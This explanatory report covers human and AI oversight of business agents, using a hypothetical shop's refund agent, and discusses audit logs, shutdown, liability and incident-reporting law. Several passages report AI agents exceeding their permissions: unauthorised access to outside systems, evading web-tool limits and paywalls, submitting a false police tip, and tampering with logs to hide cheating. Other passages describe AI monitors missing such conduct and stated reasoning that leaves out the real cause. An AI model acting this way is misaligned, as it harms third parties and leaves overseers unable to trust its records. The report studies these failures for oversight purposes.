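| Staff time a day | 33 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Faults among them | 20 | 14 |
| Faults caught, on average | 16 | 11.2 |
| Faults that get through | 4 | 8.8 |
| Staff time per fault caught | 125 minutes | 18 minutes |

The smaller review catches 70% as many faults as the full review in a tenth of the time. Reviewing the other 900 actions would take 30 more hours and catch 4.8 more faults, or one every 6.25 hours. If staff cost £20 an hour, each of those faults costs £125 to catch. That is too much to spend on catching a wrongly refused £40 refund, but very little for preventing a scald. The ranking should therefore reflect both how likely an action is to be wrong and how much harm it could do.

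The table also overstates the benefit of full review, because it assumes that reviewers stay equally alert. Full review would require more than four people to read agent actions for eight hours a day, with only one action in 50 being faulty. If their catch rate fell below 56%, they would find fewer faults than one person who reviews only the riskiest tenth and catches 80% of the faults in it. That person finds something wrong with one action in seven, which should make it easier to stay attentive.

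However, the saving depends on a good ranking. A random tenth of the actions would contain only two faults on average. The business should therefore also check a random sample of the actions it ranks as safe. Reviewing 45 of the 900 would take 90 minutes a day and catch about one fault every four days. These checks would prevent little harm directly, but within a few months they would show whether the ranking was missing something.

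### A second AI system as reviewer

An AI reviewer can check 1,000 actions without getting tired. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, which judges risky commands before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer method. If the reviewer refuses three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, a person has to decide.

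In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since improved the system, but still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

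The agent and its reviewer may also miss the same errors. If the reviewer misses 10% of faults on average, two of the 20 would get through. But suppose half the faults come from an ambiguous line in the returns policy, and the reviewer runs on the same model and misreads the line in the same way. It approves all ten of those, plus about one of the others, so 11 get through. Adding a third copy of the model would not help. A model from another developer might, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so some errors will still overlap. Fixed rules and human reviewers fail in different ways from models, so they are more useful as a second check.

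A sensible division is for the AI reviewer to check everything and for people to check whatever could do serious harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automated approval for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, such as agents that rank job applicants, the AI Act will make human oversight compulsory from December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

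- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this second confirmation for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

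Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue. Its provision on automation bias is weaker, because the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed errors. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that responsibility for this bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, and the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have both training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but a company that allowed ten seconds for each job application would have difficulty showing that its oversight was effective.

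The Act is also an imperfect fit for agents. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes, the usual forms of oversight were designed for software that gives its output to a human. A recruiter can disregard a low score from such software, but can't unsend a rejection email that an agent has already sent. An employer that wants to be able to override the agent needs to hold such emails until someone has had a chance to review them.

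### The moral crumple zone

A company can satisfy a rule about human oversight by assigning an employee to oversee a system that they can't really control. When the system fails, the employee gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the employee to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the employee protects the technology instead of the driver.

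In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps and made a partial meltdown worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver was careless, but the job required watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and reacting within seconds, which people do badly.

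Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and doesn't claim that every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

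An employee who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour could easily become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. If the employee approves a faulty refund, the log will show their name but not that they had about nine seconds to read the request. A company that knows how often tired reviewers miss errors, and still relies on their approval, bears much of the responsibility for the errors they miss.

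Companies should still name someone who is responsible for an agent. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, counts the "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability, and it arises inside companies too. Without a named owner, a worrying pattern in the logs can concern everyone without anyone being responsible for acting on it. A name also gives customers and colleagues someone to contact. The remedy for a moral crumple zone is to name the people who control the agent, who are often not the ones nearest to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which an outcome must be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it.

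### Matching authority to blame

The shop could divide responsibility for its refund agent like this:

| Person | Needs the power to | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Approve or end the agent's use, and pay for enough staff | Using the agent without the staff to supervise it |
| Customer service manager, the agent's named owner | Change its instructions and limits, set review workloads, and suspend it without asking anyone | Leaving a known fault in place, or setting workloads that nobody could handle properly |
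| Systems engineer | Grant and remove its access | Permissions it didn't need |
| Reviewer | Refuse an action, ask for more information and slow the queue | Careless decisions in cases they had the time and information to judge |

Before the shop names someone in the table, it should ask what that person could do to prevent a mistake. If the manager has to call head office to suspend the agent, someone at head office is the real owner. The agent also works at night and during holidays, so the owner needs a deputy with the same powers. In a three-person shop, one person may hold every role in the table. The table covers only who has to act inside the business and whom the business can fairly blame.

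The owner also has to check whether the reviewers are catching errors. The owner can put a few faulty cases into the queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they miss most of them, the owner should first shorten the queue or improve what it displays. Reviewers can also write down their own decision before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer, so it suits the 100 riskiest actions better than all 1,000.

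## Records, shutdown and incident response

If reviewers miss a faulty decision, the shop usually learns of it from a customer complaint, perhaps weeks later. By then the builder may have changed the agent, and nobody at the shop remembers the case. Everyone has to rely on the audit log, which records the agent's instructions, permissions and actions and is protected against alteration.

Suppose a customer bought a £45 kettle in the shop's December sale and asked for a refund 40 days later. The shop allows 60 days for sale purchases instead of its usual 30, but the agent refused on the grounds that the deadline had passed. To find out why, the shop needs these entries.

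| Entry | What the log should hold in this case |
|---|---|
| Who set the task | The customer's account, their exact message and the time |
| Version | The model's exact version, the wrapper's release and the settings of both |
| Instructions | The full text that the wrapper sent to the model on each call |
| Permissions | What the agent could do that day, such as refunds up to £50 |
| Tool calls | Each request to the order database and the policy file, with the full reply |
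| Approvals | Any reviewer's name, what their screen showed and how long they had it open |
| Results | The refusal email, and the order's status before and after |

If the customer typed the number of an older order, the lookup returned a purchase from last spring, and the user's own mistake caused the refusal. The shop should still correct it, but no supplier owes anything. If the policy file in the log gives 30 days for everything, the shop, as deployer, is at fault because it forgot to add the sale terms. If the lookup returned the whole policy but the text sent to the model stops before the paragraph on sales, the agent builder is at fault because the wrapper cut the text short. If the model received the right order and the full policy and refused anyway, the mistake arose in the developer's model.

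That last finding doesn't prove the developer was careless, because every model makes some mistakes. The builder can learn more by sending the same text to the same version of the model 100 times. If three replies are refusals, this was a rare error of the kind staff review is meant to catch. If 90 are refusals, the model consistently misreads such policies, and the developer or the builder could have found this by testing. This test works only while the developer keeps the old version available.

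The shop owes the customer £45 in all four cases. The log then helps the shop decide what to fix and whether to ask a supplier for money.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The log should also keep any reasoning the model wrote, but this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a plausible explanation can still omit the actual reason for an action.

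A better method is to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. To test whether belief in a simulation explained the behaviour, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so belief in a simulation can't have been the whole cause.

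The shop can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the refusal email also mentioned that the customer had dropped the kettle. If the builder removes that detail from the customer's message and the model still refuses just as often, the drop wasn't the reason for the refusal, even though the email mentioned it.

### Privacy, cost and tampering

A complete log also contains customers' addresses, purchases and complaints, some of them about injuries. British and EU data protection law lets the shop keep personal data only as long as it needs them, but a customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. One workable compromise is to keep the full text for six months, the minimum that the AI Act sets for deployers of high-risk systems, and after that only the order number, versions, tool calls and amounts. The shop must suspend deletion for any case already in dispute,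 since a court may order it to hand over the records. The wrapper should also remove passwords and tokens before it writes an entry. Otherwise, the next agent to read the log may find a credential, as the agent at PocketOS did in an unrelated file.

Staff time costs far more than storing logs. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and each leaves 150 kilobytes of text, a year's logs take up about 55 gigabytes, which costs around a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. If an engineer spends two hours at £50 an hour tracing one refusal, the shop has spent £100 on a £45 dispute. In most such cases the shop should pay, and save its investigations for large losses and for patterns, such as a jump in refusals the day after an update.

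People with something to hide may want to change the log, and agents sometimes change records too. OpenAI's agents interfered with logs to hide their cheating in the Hugging Face tests, and Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records or mislabelled a transcript. The agent should therefore not have permission to edit or delete log entries.

The logging software can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. A person who controls the whole log could do this, so the shop should send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as its insurer. Fingerprints can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, so staff also have to compare the log with the payment service's records.

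### When several companies' agents share a task

Now suppose the customer's shopping agent requests the refund, and the shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether the kettle has come back. The courier's agent confuses two parcels and answers no, so the shop's agent refuses the refund. Each company's log covers only its own part of the exchange, under its own reference number, and the customer may not know that the courier's agent exists.

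Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that such chains break current law's assumption that a human authorised the particular system that acted. A coordinating agent can choose its helpers while it works, but the law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its workers depends on who authorised the work. Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers only with evidence of what each contributed, and most such systems don't record what passed between the agents.

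Srinivasan adds that California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming their AI's autonomy, doesn't specify which of three companies loses that defence. The law is clearer than this suggests, because it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. But the shop could argue that it never "used" the courier's agent, which its own agent picked, and no court seems to have ruled on that argument.

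Srinivasan proposes three rules. Every handoff between agents would leave a record of which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would carry a standard identity that others can verify. Legislators would decide how the companies involved share liability.

The case for compulsory records is strong here, because the shop can demand logs from its agent builder by contract but has no contract with a company whose agent its own agent found a second ago. Much of the technology exists already. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for recording agents' actions across systems. But a shared record of every message would spread the customer's data to three companies. They need only store the same task number and a fingerprint of each message, while each keeps the content it sent or received. The record should also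 name the deployer, because a developer's name wouldn't identify the courier that gave its agent access to the wrong parcels.

Signed delegation would fill part of that gap. The customer's device creates a short statement of what the agent may do, such as seek a refund on one order until Friday and share only the order number. It adds a digital signature, a code that others can check but can't forge without the customer's secret key. When the agent passes on part of the job, it attaches the original statement and signs a narrower one. The shop's software checks the signatures before it acts, and an investigator can later see at which step somebody exceeded a limit. But a signature doesn't prove that an agent understood its instructions or gave a correct answer, so the courier's agent could still mix up the parcels even if every signature were valid.

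*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person, and recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. An injured person could use the registry to find out whom to sue. It would do nothing about unregistered agents, a limit the paper acknowledges, and compulsory registration would burden someone who runs an open-source agent at home to sort email.

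Srinivasan leaves open how to divide the loss. If each company is liable for the whole amount, the customer gets paid, but a small courier might end up paying for everyone. If each company pays only its share, the customer has to prove the shares. The third option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give the developer a good reason to keep records, but it seems to target the wrong company when a deployer decided which outside agents its agent could call. Presuming that the deployer is responsible, and letting it claim from its suppliers, would fit the refund case better.

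### How to stop an agent

Suppose the shop's agent starts refunding the wrong customers at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, and the owner's deputy notices an hour later. Closing the chat window stops new requests but not the work already under way.

The deputy first has to revoke the agent's credentials at every service it uses, along with those of any helper agent that has its own. Some services check only that a credential is genuine and unexpired, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a ten-minute credential may keep working for up to ten minutes after revocation. The revocation control must also be somewhere the agent can't reach. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that can use separate hardware to quarantine an escaping agent.

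Next, the deputy should pause any queued work. Refunds may be waiting for the bank's morning run, emails may be scheduled, and many programs automatically retry failed requests. The deputy should not empty these queues, because most of the items may be correct.

The same is true of undoing the agent's actions. If the agent paid 60 refunds in that hour and 12 were wrong, reversing all of them would harm 48 customers who were owed the money, so staff have to work through the log. They can cancel a replacement kettle before dispatch, but once a refund has reached the customer, they can only ask for it back. They should also look for half-finished tasks, such as an order marked as refunded when no payment went out, and copy the logs before anyone reinstalls the software.

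The shop can't switch off the courier's agent or the customer's, but it can refuse their requests, which is easier if each agent has its own identity. It can also call the companies that run them, if it has phone numbers that someone answers outside office hours. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. While the shop's own agent is off, staff have to handle refund requests, so the shop should practise the whole procedure once on a quiet day.

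### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced on 23 July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the government order the largest AI companies to stop their systems. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. Companies would be covered if they ran such a system or built it into another, offered it to others, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually.

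Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
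- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data and, where feasible, warn users. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this wouldn't suspend the order, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also seek review in a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules.

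The bill's definition of lost control is so broad that, read literally, it might include the PocketOS deletion. That would be a poor reason to switch off Claude for everyone, so much would depend on how "proportionate" is interpreted. Yet the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the announcement, which may explain the poor fit.

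In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus that month, so he would be well placed to try again if it fails. The kettle shop earns far too little for the bill to cover it, but a shutdown order against the developer of its model would also stop the shop's refund agent.

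### What Anthropic's incidents show about detection

A shutdown depends on somebody noticing a problem, and even a leading developer can be slow to notice. Anthropic found the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 70 working years, so logs on this scale are useful only if software can search them.

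Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

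On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and Claude filled in and submitted the form as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They said in a statement that technology companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

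A spam label on the police site, rather than anything Anthropic did at the time, kept the harm small. Anthropic could probably have prevented it by letting an agent that practises on random websites read pages but not submit forms. Notifying the police sooner would have taken Anthropic very little effort, while a false tip that reached a detective could have wasted weeks of work.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This reliably stops such accidents during tests but makes the tests less realistic, and a business whose agent has to place orders online can't do the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower measure that is easier to adapt. Software detects unexpected internet access or attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A shop could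 use the same sequence when its agent requests a refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase.

OpenAI also detected its agents' behaviour late in the Hugging Face incident. Blycha and colleagues note that the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court may now consider how much monitoring is enough.

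### Who has to report an incident

California, New York and the EU have rules on reporting AI incidents, but these rules apply mainly to developers of the most powerful models and to high-risk systems.

| Law | Who reports | What | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
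| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents, which it defines in much the same way | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers; deployers must alert the provider and the authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure |

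The last row will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules begin to apply. Federal law may also change the first two rows. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding new incident-reporting duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that an outline from one of the bill's sponsors on 19 November would instead keep state laws that are more protective. Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

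These deadlines would have made little difference in Philadelphia. Nobody died or was injured, so the false tip falls outside California's definition, and none of these laws gave the police a right to be told about it. The deadlines in California and the EU also run from when the company learns of an incident. A developer that takes seven months to find one still has its full 15 days to report it in California, and the law doesn't penalize the delay in finding it.

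These rules mostly don't cover ordinary deployers. The kettle shop doesn't train models, so California's and New York's laws don't apply to it, and the EU's would apply only if it used an agent for something high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Older laws may still require a report. If the agent emails a customer's address and complaint to a stranger, the shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours under EU data protection law, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agent wrongly refuses 300 refunds, the shop generally doesn't have to report it to anyone. The agent builder may not have to tell the shop about a fault found at another customer's business, so the shop should ask for a contract term that requires notice within a day or two.
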